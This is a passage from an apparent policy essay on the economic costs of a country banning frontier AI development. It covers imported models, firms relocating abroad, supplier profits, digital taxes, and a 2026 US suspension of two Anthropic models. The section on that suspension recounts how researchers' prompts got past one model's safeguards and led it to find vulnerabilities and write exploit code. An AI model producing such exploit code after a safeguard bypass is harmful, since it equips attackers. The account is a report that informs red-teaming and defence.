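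Investment could matter nearly as much. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts private AI investment at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. If a tenth of the American money moved to China, Chinese investment would more than triple. Most of that money probably could not move, because US Treasury rules in force since January 2025 bar Americans from investing in Chinese companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations. Staff can move more easily. Leahy and Alfour's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* notes that several researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have already returned to China to work for technology companies or start their own.

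Chips would probably determine how good the Chinese models available to the United States were, since Chinese companies already have capable researchers but cannot replace Nvidia soon. The United States could therefore improve the models it imports by letting Chinese developers buy more chips.

### American laws against Chinese AI

All of this assumes that Americans are allowed to use Chinese models, and many American politicians want to stop them. In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would ban imports of AI technology developed in China. Taken literally, the bill would cover downloaded models as well as subscriptions. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices the same month, and other states and several federal agencies did the same. Those bans apply only to governments' own use, as would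 the No Adversarial AI Act, so private companies can still use Chinese models.

The executive branch could go further without a new law. The Commerce Department can forbid transactions in information technology from countries it classes as foreign adversaries, including China. In 2024 the department used this power to ban the sale of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It could likewise prohibit American firms from using a Chinese model that the development ban allows.

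Americans lose little by blocking Chinese AI while they have better models of their own. After a development ban they would lose more every year, and businesses would lobby to keep the imports open. Security officials would have stronger reasons to object, though, because the country would depend on a rival for its best models. Cybersecurity is an obvious worry. Epoch AI's researchers found that GLM 5.3 could build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks it as the best open-weight model for such work. American defenders would want a model at least as good as the attackers', and within a year or two they might have to use a Chinese one.

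A government that banned development for fear of losing control of AI might accept a safe model from any country, but it would still need the votes of legislators who care where the model came from. The United States could easily end up in the bottom row of the table, with no Chinese imports and no new models at home.

### Could American companies train abroad and sell the models back?

An American company that moved its training to Britain or the United Arab Emirates could stay at the frontier, and its customers would not be buying from China. Leahy and Alfour, who work at ControlAI, the group behind the British bill, argue that companies would do this if the United States banned new data centres. They have a reason to stress this weakness, because they oppose such a ban and want an international prohibition on superintelligence instead. But a purely territorial ban would not prevent companies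 from moving.

Foreign suppliers would need time to expand. About 18 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is outside the United States and China. That is a quarter of the American amount, and much of it already has other users. Companies could direct new chips abroad fairly quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing power manufacturers add each quarter has been doubling about every nine months. At that rate, manufacturers would ship more computing power in the year after a ban than the world has installed so far.

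Finding somewhere to put the chips would be harder. Everlyn and colleagues count about 31 gigawatts of data centres outside the United States and China, just over half the American total, and that figure includes ordinary data centres with no room for AI. But a company could take its finished models and code with it, so it would not have to start again. A delay of one to three years seems more likely than a permanent loss. Meanwhile, the old American data centres could run finished models for customers.

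For a US ban to follow companies abroad, as MIRI's "do-not-assist" duties would, Congress would have to say so explicitly, because American courts otherwise presume that a law applies only inside the country. The law would also have to state that it covers foreign subsidiaries that American companies control. Congress would have a precedent in the Commerce Department's October 2022 rule, which required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Many American engineers then stopped working there.

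An American company could still sell its models and code to a foreign one, and its foreign staff could join the buyer. To prevent this, the law would need to control the export of model parameters and training methods. It would also need to stop American investors from funding frontier training elsewhere, as the Treasury rules already do for China.

Chips are the easiest of these to control, because American companies design most of them, but some still get past the existing controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that about $3 billion of chips were smuggled to China through Malaysia. At 2025 prices, that sum would buy roughly 96,000 H100s, more than the estimated total capacity of Horinger.

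Senator Sanders's bills deal with only part of this. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) describes the data centre bill that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced in March 2026. The bill would impose a moratorium at home and ban exports of AI computing infrastructure to countries that lack safeguards for safety, workers and the environment. The announcement mentions no limits on American staff or investors abroad. A company could still move to a country whose safeguards passed the test, and how many countries would pass depends on how strictly officials read the word "guarantee". The September bill to ban superintelligence would also need explicit wording to cover training in another country.

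Each of these measures would also reduce what the United States could import. Nearly every frontier developer outside China relies on American chips, and Chinese developers use them when they can get them. If Congress cut off chip exports to stop companies from relocating, it would also slow the foreign developers whose models Americans hoped to buy. Americans could probably buy excellent models from their own relocated companies if Congress allowed the exports, but the training would then continue abroad.

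### France and the United Kingdom

France's only developer of large general-purpose models, Mistral, is not at the frontier. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 135 on the Epoch index, about 12 points below OpenAI's o3, released three weeks earlier. A French ban would leave better American and Chinese models on sale, so by the subtraction at the start of this section, France would lose no capability. It would lose an industry and a fallback in case foreign suppliers withdrew. Its neighbours would lose that fallback too, so a ban on Mistral would matter more to Germany or Spain than a Norwegian ban would.

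The British case is more complicated because the country's main developer belongs to an American company. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists its Gemini models under both the United States and the United Kingdom. If Britain banned frontier development, Google could transfer the work to California and keep selling Gemini to British customers. The move might slow Google, one of the three leading American suppliers, for a while, and some researchers would refuse to leave London. Britain could try to forbid its citizens from doing the same work in California, but it has no authority over Google's American staff and makes few of the chips they use. Because Britain could hardly prevent the move, British users would probably keep access to models about as good as before.

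## What would the country pay foreign suppliers, and what income would it give up?

A Norwegian company that subscribes to Claude already pays an American supplier. It would pay the same if Norway banned frontier training, so its bill is a cost of using AI, not of the ban. If a US ban forced an American company to replace Claude with a Chinese model, the company's payments would start going abroad, but the loss to the United States would be much smaller than the full bill.

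Suppose, with invented figures, that the American company pays $100 a month for AI. About $85 covers chips, electricity, buildings and ordinary salaries. The other $15 is economic rent, which here means income above what those people and that capital could earn elsewhere. After a ban, the $100 goes to China, but the people and equipment the $85 paid for can produce something else, including exports that pay for the imported AI. The lasting loss is the $15, plus anything extra the foreign supplier charges. The country also loses income temporarily while people look for new jobs and data centres stand idle.

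### What importing countries pay now

Quach and Huang estimate that the ASEAN+3 economies other than China (the members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, plus Japan and South Korea) spent up to $4.1 billion on OpenAI's services in 2025. That is about 0.7 per cent of what they pay foreign suppliers for digitally delivered services (those provided over a computer network).

One estimate multiplies OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $25 billion by each economy's share of the world's visits to ChatGPT. Japan accounts for 4.23 per cent of visits, so its estimated share of revenue is $1.06 billion. A lower estimate counts only consumer subscriptions, roughly 60 per cent of OpenAI's revenue, which reduces the regional total to about $2.5 billion.

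| Economy | Estimated yearly payments to OpenAI ($ million) | Share of digitally delivered service imports (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 635–1,058 | 0.35–0.59 |
| Indonesia | 494–823 | 1.6–2.7 |
| Philippines | 350–583 | 2.4–4.0 |
| South Korea | 335–558 | 0.38–0.63 |
| Singapore | 81–135 | 0.04–0.07 |
| Cambodia | 12–20 | 1.8–3.0 |

The method assumes OpenAI earns as much from a visit from Manila as from one from Tokyo. Filipinos are probably less likely to pay for a subscription, so the figures for poorer countries are probably too high. The regional total is probably also too high for 2025, because the revenue and traffic figures come from 2026 and OpenAI was growing quickly.

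The omissions, by contrast, make the estimate too low. It leaves out Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and the AI that suppliers bundle into cloud contracts and office software. It also misses some of the spending on OpenAI's own models. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that when a customer buys a dollar's worth of OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI records only its cut of about 20 cents as revenue. An estimate based on OpenAI's revenue therefore misses about 80 cents of each dollar spent this way. Anthropic records the whole dollar when it sells through a cloud company, so adding the two companies' revenues would not give a reliable total.

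Quach and Huang call their result an order-of-magnitude estimate, which seems right. Even its upper end is only about 0.02 per cent of Japan's GDP and 0.12 per cent of the Philippines', far smaller than the ten-year income gains in the OECD-Harvard model.

The bill will grow, though. If AI services reach 2 per cent of total output by 2040 and imports meet 78 per cent of demand (the WTO economists' upper figure), a country would pay foreign suppliers about 1.6 per cent of its output. Total output includes sales between firms and is roughly twice GDP, so the payments would be about 3 per cent of GDP. The WTO's estimate that importers gain 10.7 to 13 per cent is already net of most of this cost, since GDP excludes the value of imported inputs.

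### Why the trade statistics do not show it

Official statistics have no separate line for AI, so no government can look up how much its country spends on AI imports. Depending on the contract, statisticians may record a payment under computer services, charges for intellectual property or other business services. A bank that buys cloud storage and a language model in one contract may not know how much it spent on the model.

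Some payments do not appear as imports. In an example from Quach and Huang, a Singaporean firm buys from the local branch of Amazon's cloud business and pays in Singapore dollars, which counts as a domestic sale. The branch may later send money to its American parent as profit or as payment for software rights, computing capacity or equipment, but by then nothing links the money to AI. Other suppliers bill a whole region from one headquarters, so a Vietnamese purchase can show up as an import from Singapore.

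About 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales were made through cloud companies that resell its services, such as Amazon and Google, and about a third of its revenue came from outside the United States, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese news item on the company's prospectus. If that foreign share held in the first nine months of 2026, when Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion, the company earned about $11 billion from foreign customers in that period.

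A government that wanted a better figure would need information from the suppliers or the buyers. Quach and Huang recommend combining trade data with tax records, payment data, surveys of firms and disclosures from suppliers. A country planning a development ban would benefit from collecting this information before the ban, because otherwise it would have no baseline for judging whether prices rose afterwards.

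### The same capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

*The Price of Progress* (2025), by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured what it costs to reach a given score on standard tests in science, mathematics and programming. It multiplied the number of tokens each model used by the price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. An earlier study by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test, but it measured the price per token and did not account for newer models using many more tokens.

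The cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year over the same period, because the models grew larger and reasoned for longer. If an importer spends $100 on a frontier task this year, the same quality could cost $10 to $20 next year, while the new frontier could cost $300 to $1,800. A firm's bill should therefore shrink if it only needs last year's quality, but may grow every year if its rivals use the newest models and it has to keep up.

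Woolf (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%*, cites data from Vercel, which routes requests to many models. In that data, the average price of a token fell to 43 per cent of its April 2026 level by October. Companies' total spending still rose. The research firm Gartner (2026) expects spending to keep rising because an AI agent uses 5 to 30 times as many tokens on a task as an ordinary chatbot. It also expects that suppliers will not pass on all of their savings to business customers.

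How much suppliers pass on depends on competition. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, measured this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. The score for the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, about the score of a market with five equal firms, and OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 per cent. The market is far more competitive than it was, but still highly concentrated by the standard of American competition authorities, who apply that label to any score above 1,800.

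Prices reflect this rivalry. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of a small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80 per cent. Woolf notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro would otherwise have been better value. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic announced cheaper models on the same day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cost 40 to 60 per cent less to use than the model it replaced, and Anthropic said it needed less computation to run.

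However, better algorithms, which cut costs about threefold a year, contributed more to the longer fall in prices than either cheaper hardware or tougher competition. Gundlach and colleagues estimated the effect of shrinking profit margins by comparing closed models with open-weight ones, which anyone can host and which therefore sell for close to what they cost to run. Prices of closed models fell only slightly faster, so shrinking margins do not explain most of the fall. An importer with few suppliers to choose from should still benefit from falling costs, though a supplier with no serious rival could keep more of the savings.

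### Could suppliers raise prices after a ban?

A supplier can charge customers up to the point where they would be better off with someone else. Suppose the best foreign model is worth $100 a month to a customer. A domestic model is worth $80 and costs $30, which leaves the customer $50 better off, so the foreign supplier can charge at most $50. The government then bans the domestic developer, and over time its model becomes too old to compete. The next best choice is an open-weight model worth $60 that costs $20 to run, leaving the customer $40 better off. The foreign supplier can now raise its price to $60. The ban has cost the customer $10 a month, a 20 per cent price increase, even though the customer never used the domestic model.

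A Norwegian ban would not change prices, since no Norwegian developer holds them down now. A French ban would remove Mistral, which limits prices only for simpler work. An American ban would remove three leading competitors. Chinese suppliers would no longer have to compete with them on price, though many Chinese developers compete with each other and several publish their models' parameters.

Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because customers only have to be able to switch. In October 2026 Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters that runs on two Mac Studio desktop computers. A development ban in the United States would leave that model available but stop Meta from training its successor, so it would limit prices less as better closed models appeared. Prices would then depend heavily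 on whether Chinese developers kept releasing their best models openly once they had no American rivals to undercut.

Customers also have to be willing to switch. In May 2026, Anthropic's models did 57 per cent of the coding work of hundreds of engineers at Rippling, an American software company, and OpenAI's did 16 per cent. The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity* reports that OpenAI's share has since overtaken Anthropic's, partly because OpenAI charged less. Switching is easy in coding because an engineer can often change models by changing a setting. A bank that has tested one model for two years, fitted it into its systems and cleared it with a regulator would need a much bigger saving to switch.

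Suppliers already try to use this advantage. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic resists giving discounts to business customers who have used up the tokens they bought, and OpenAI has tried to win those customers with more flexible terms. An importing country is safest from price rises when at least two capable suppliers want its business, wherever they are based.

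Competition between suppliers does not protect the importing country if the suppliers' government takes a share of their revenue. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. A producer country could put a similar charge on AI services sold to foreigners. Every supplier in that country would have to pay it, so none could win customers by leaving it out.

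### How much profit is there to lose?

Frontier developers' revenue is growing very fast, but so far their profits are small or negative. Anthropic's accounts are the most detailed public example, because it published a prospectus before it listed on the stock market in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent in three months, and its adjusted operating profit was about $1.8 billion, or 11 per cent of revenue. Adjusted profit leaves out some costs, often including pay in shares. *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company's losses grew.

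Much of Anthropic's reported loss is a poor measure of how its business is doing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes an $80 billion loss to investors' notes, which the company had to revalue when its own shares rose. In the first half of the year, the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it paid out. Mowshowitz counts $141 billion raised from investors since the company began, of which $131 billion is still unspent.

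But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend $900.9 billion on infrastructure, more than 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Milwaukee Sun's *Anthropic prices IPO at USD 83 per share* names Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD as its suppliers of computing systems. Some of the economic rent from frontier AI therefore goes to companies that design chips or lease out computers. A development ban would leave both businesses legal. They would lose orders for training but could still supply equipment for inference.

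Investors expect Anthropic to make much larger profits later. The company was worth $1.5 trillion on its first day of trading (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). To give shareholders a 7 per cent return on that value, it would need profits of about $105 billion a year indefinitely, which is more than its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, or smaller profits that kept growing. If the United States banned frontier development, most of the $1.5 trillion would disappear, because it depends almost entirely on models that the company has yet to build. Foreign shareholders would bear part of the loss.

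### Do innovators keep only 2 per cent?

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent of the value their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. The rest went to customers, mostly through lower prices. If frontier AI were similar, a country that banned development and imported AI services instead would give up a very small part of the total benefit.

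Nordhaus counted only profits above a normal return on investment. He inferred from American data on profits and productivity that innovators at first keep about 7 per cent of the value, and that competition then wears this away by about 20 per cent a year. A simplified version of his calculation is:

share kept = initial share × discount rate / (discount rate + rate at which profits fade)

With a discount rate of 9 per cent, this gives 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or 2.2 per cent.

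Neither of his inputs obviously suits frontier AI. A few companies sell the best models, so they may keep much more than 7 per cent at first. On the other hand, Chinese developers catch up with a new American model in well under a year, so the profit from any one model should fade far faster than 20 per cent a year. The same formula shows how much each assumption matters:

| Share of the value kept at first | Share kept overall if half the profit is gone in 3.5 years | Share kept overall if half is gone in 5.5 months |
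|---|---|---|
| 7% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| 50% | 15.5% | 2.8% |

To get close to 15 per cent, a developer would have to both keep half of the initial value and hold off imitators for years. This could happen if AI speeds up AI research so much that the leader pulls away from everyone else. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to do that, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

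Anthropic's share price provides a rough check on Nordhaus's figure of 2.2 per cent. If $105 billion a year were 2.2 per cent of the value that Anthropic's models create, that value would be about $4.8 trillion a year. The WTO's projected gain for 2040 is equivalent to roughly $15 trillion a year in today's world economy. Anthropic would then account for about a third of the gain, which is conceivable for one of three leading suppliers. Nordhaus's figure therefore fits the share price if AI is as valuable as the WTO expects. If the gain were closer to Acemoglu's forecast, the lowest that the WTO reviews, it would be worth less than $1 trillion a year after a decade, and $105 billion would be over 10 per cent of it. In that case, either investors have paid too much or suppliers will keep a far larger share of the value than innovators usually do.

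Another problem is that 2.2 per cent is too low for an exporter, which collects profits from users everywhere but receives only its own users' share of the benefit. If a third of sales are abroad, as with Anthropic in 2025, total profits are one and a half times the profits on home sales, and the figure rises to 3.3 per cent of the benefit at home. If three quarters of sales were abroad, it would be 8.8 per cent. A small country with a very successful AI exporter would have more to lose from a ban, relative to its size, than the United States.

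### Wages, taxes and know-how

If the government bans frontier training, an AI researcher who earns $1 million a year and could earn $400,000 at a bank loses $600,000 a year. Only that difference counts as a cost of the ban, because the bank gains $400,000 worth of work. For electricians, accountants and cleaners, whose pay is much the same in any industry, the lasting loss is close to zero. If the researcher moves to London instead, the country loses all the tax she would have paid. But it also has one fewer person sharing its income, so income per person falls by much less than her salary.

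The government would lose some of the tax on profits, high salaries and gains on shares. This tax is already part of the country's lost income, so adding it on top would count it twice. If a company would have made $10 billion and paid $2 billion of it in tax, the country loses $10 billion in total, including the treasury's $2 billion. The split still matters politically because only the lost tax affects a finance minister's budget. Young companies that reinvest heavily tend to pay little corporate tax, so in the early years most of the lost revenue would probably be tax that staff and shareholders would have paid.

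The value of lost know-how is harder to estimate. People leave frontier laboratories to start other companies, and the laboratories' suppliers learn to build better equipment. A 1993 study by the economists Adam Jaffe, Manuel Trajtenberg and Rebecca Henderson found that American patents cited earlier patents from the same city more often than the location of the industry could explain, which suggests that knowledge spreads more easily to neighbours. Nordhaus's 2.2 per cent excludes any such benefit to nearby firms, because it is not part of the innovator's profits. A country that closed its laboratories would lose some of this benefit, and the loss would grow as former staff fell behind, but nobody has measured it for frontier AI.

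A country can recover some of the profit by owning shares in foreign suppliers. A plain development ban would not stop a Norwegian pension fund from buying Anthropic's stock, though a broad "do-not-assist" rule against funding frontier research would. The fund would pay a price that already reflects the profits investors expect, so it should expect only an ordinary return. But the shares would work as insurance, because the customers' pension funds would gain if AI suppliers became unexpectedly profitable at their customers' expense.

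The United States would lose far less income if its companies could continue developing AI abroad. If Anthropic trained its models in Britain under American ownership, for example, its American shareholders would still receive their share of the profits, and the American government could tax some of the income of the company's foreign subsidiaries.

### Can taxes recover some of the money?

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there. So an AI supplier that serves Kenya from a data centre in Ohio can have many Kenyan customers and owe Kenya no corporate tax. Several governments have responded with digital services taxes, which apply to a company's revenue from local users.

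Since 2020, Britain has taxed large companies' revenue from search engines, social media and online marketplaces at 2 per cent. An ordinary subscription to an AI model would probably fall outside those categories, so most governments would need to change the law to tax it. The tax would raise only a modest amount for now. A rate of 3 per cent on the whole $4.1 billion in the ASEAN+3 estimate would bring in $123 million, divided among a dozen economies.

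Suppliers can pass a digital services tax on to their customers. When Britain introduced its tax, Google added a 2 per cent fee to bills for advertisements shown there, so British advertisers bore much of the cost. If competition leaves AI suppliers with almost no rent, they have to pass on nearly all of the tax, and the government collects it from its own citizens. A supplier with market power absorbs more. In the textbook case of a monopolist with constant costs and a straight-line demand curve, a fixed tax on each unit raises the price by half the tax, and the other half comes out of the supplier's profit. The tax therefore recovers most when foreign suppliers are overcharging and the importing country has the most to recover.

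The United States has fought these taxes. Canada dropped its own in June 2025, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. A small country that depends on American models would find it hard to hold out longer. An American government that had banned development would itself want such a tax, to collect some revenue from Chinese suppliers.

Value added tax (VAT), by contrast, is a tax on consumption. The European Union and many governments elsewhere make foreign suppliers charge it on digital services sold to consumers. The customer pays the same rate on a domestic model as on an imported one, so a development ban should not reduce VAT revenue. However, VAT does not recover any of the supplier's profit. Most businesses can reclaim the VAT on what they buy, and subscriptions bring in less than 20 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, so the tax would apply mainly to a small part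 of the market. Banks, insurers and hospitals often cannot reclaim VAT, because their own services are exempt. Those that cannot would pay the full rate on imported AI, even though finance is among the industries with the most to gain from it.

### An account for two countries

The cost of a development ban in a given year is:

cost of the ban = lost profits and taxes + higher import prices + value lost to weaker or interrupted service

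The formula counts wages above what people could earn elsewhere along with lost profits. It excludes payments for imported AI, except for any increase in price. The last term, S, has no assigned value here because it depends on how good the foreign models are and how reliably the country can access them.

This example uses two countries, and all its figures are assumptions. The first is about as rich as Norway, has no frontier developer and spends 0.5 per cent of its GDP on imported AI. The second is nearly as large as the United States. Its AI companies sell $200 billion of services at home and, like Anthropic in 2025, earn a third of their revenue abroad. Fifteen per cent of their revenue is profit above a normal return. After the ban, customers buy the same amount from foreign suppliers at prices 20 per cent higher, as in the earlier example of the $50 model.

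| Yearly amounts | No frontier developer | Large AI industry |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | $500 billion | $30 trillion |
| Spending on AI at home before the ban | $2.5 billion | $200 billion |
| Sales of AI abroad before the ban | 0 | $100 billion |
| Payments to foreign suppliers after the ban | $2.5 billion | $240 billion |
| Lost profits, including the tax on them | 0 | $45 billion |
| Lost wages above the normal rate, including tax | 0 | $10 billion |
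| Higher import prices | 0 | $40 billion |
| Weaker or interrupted service | S₁ | S₂ |
| Cost of the ban | S₁ | $95 billion + S₂ |

The first country pays foreign suppliers $2.5 billion, but none of this is a loss caused by the ban. S₁ is also zero unless the ban makes the service worse. But the country gives up the chance of having a frontier developer one day. If it had a 5 per cent chance of an industry that earned $1 billion a year in rent, that chance was worth $50 million a year, or 0.01 per cent of GDP.

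In the second country, payments abroad rise from zero to $240 billion, but the cost before S₂ is $95 billion, or 0.3 per cent of GDP. A 3 per cent digital services tax would collect $7.2 billion, and if suppliers absorbed half of it, the country would recover $3.6 billion from them. The industry used about $245 billion of labour, equipment and other inputs, and if a fifth of them stood idle for the first year of the ban, the country would have a one-time loss of another $49 billion.

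These results depend heavily on the industry's size and profitability. If profits were 40 per cent of revenue, the yearly cost (before S₂) would rise to $170 billion. If the industry were ten times as large at the original margin, the cost would be $950 billion, or 3.2 per cent of GDP. The larger industry is the better assumption for people who expect AI to take over most work, but they would also have to raise their estimate of the benefits.

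S₂ could easily be larger than everything else in the account. Suppose that using AI adds 5 per cent to the second country's income, or $1.5 trillion a year. If the benefit from foreign models were a tenth smaller than the benefit from domestic ones would have been, S₂ would be $150 billion a year, more than the lost profits, lost wages and higher prices combined.

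## Can a foreign government or company cut off access?

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models, and within hours nobody could use them. The order stayed in force for 18 days. An importing country can therefore lose access to a frontier model overnight, even if it is an American ally and its supplier wants to keep selling.

### The suspension of June 2026

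Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

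Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

After the government learned of the Amazon report, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. The letter required a licence to provide either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners working in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

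On 26 June, a second letter let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, including foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies qualified, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Cyber defenders outside the United States waited longest, because Anthropic was then still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its foreign partners.

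Fable 5 was slightly less useful when it came back. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

### The government's reasons and legal powers

The government did not publish its evidence. The fullest account of its position came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares that account with Anthropic's. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had shown that users could get around Fable 5's safeguards and obtain the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

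Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the flaw as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. The company objected that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It later reported that every other model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, the order did little to keep that capability from attackers. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the results, but the government did lift the controls after a fairly small fix.

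Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the Commerce Department's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence from a particular company if a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China or Russia. The department can impose such a requirement through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately, without public consultation. It had often sent these letters to chip companies that sell to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreigner in the world.

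The order's legal basis was open to challenge. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that using cloud software from abroad is not an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it. An essay published by the Harvard Law Review notes that the letter targeted the models themselves and did not identify any specific dangerous output.

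Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, but the suspension ended within a week of the first reports of the lawsuit. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. An importer that relied on winning in an American court would probably wait far longer than 18 days.

### What users lost

Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the suspension harmed users. Legion alleges in a lawsuit that the suspension significantly harmed its business. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the models into their daily work and had to stop in the middle of tasks.

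Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, so few firms can have depended on it heavily. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that some companies' software switches to the newest model automatically, so some firms probably came to depend on it without choosing to. Those firms could go back to Opus 4.8, which most of them had been using the week before. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly in the following quarter, so customers evidently did not leave in large numbers.

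The suspension is therefore good evidence of how quickly access can end. It says little about how much harm a cut-off would do, because a firm that had used a model for two years and reorganised its staff around it would lose much more.

### The reaction in Europe

The European Union had just announced a plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and AI. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said the case "further underlines Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to CEPA, a Washington research institute focused on US-European relations. Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament who used to work for Meta, said Europe should build its own frontier AI. French President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight.

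Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models*, compares the reaction to the embargo with the one in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Kerry, who was acting secretary of commerce at the time, recalls that President Obama made matters worse by assuring Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, implying that it did apply to everyone else. A rule against all foreigners similarly put allies in the same category as adversaries.

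At the G7 summit that June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, proposed giving "trusted partners" privileged access to the latest models. An ally with that status would be better off than a country without it, but would still depend on the US government to maintain it.

### Other ways to lose access

A developer can also limit a new model to selected customers from the start. Anthropic announced an earlier version of Mythos in April 2026 and opened it to a few dozen organisations. Kerry heard foreign diplomats complain that only American organisations could take part at first. The public got a model of that class, Fable 5, about two months later.

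On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI called this a temporary step and said it did not want such a process to "become the long-term default". A staged release does less harm than a suspension because nobody relies on the model yet, but it can put foreign firms weeks or months behind American competitors with every new model.

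Companies also refuse to serve some countries. OpenAI blocked access to its API from China in July 2024. Anthropic went further in September 2025 by excluding companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are in China or other places it does not serve. Sometimes a company stays away because of local law. In 2024 Meta decided not to release a new Llama model that could handle images in the European Union, and blamed unpredictable regulation there.

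A supplier may cut off a single customer to comply with foreign sanctions. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

Developers routinely withdraw old models. Anthropic normally gives at least 60 days' notice, but OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning when it introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying users after complaints. The replacement is usually better, but a hospital that has validated one model for reading medical notes must test the new one before relying on it.

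If a frontier AI developer became insolvent, an importer would be more likely to face slower progress or higher prices than a sudden shutdown. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the frontier companies commercially fragile because they depend on investors' confidence, but expect that another company would buy a failed developer and keep its service running, perhaps at different prices.

Finally, a developer can use its best model internally and sell only weaker ones. Customers would lose nothing they already had, so they might not notice. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch index, holding a model back for six months would put the developer about 7 points ahead of its customers. The gap would matter most if the developer used the model to speed up its own research, because the lead would then grow.

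### American policy in late 2026

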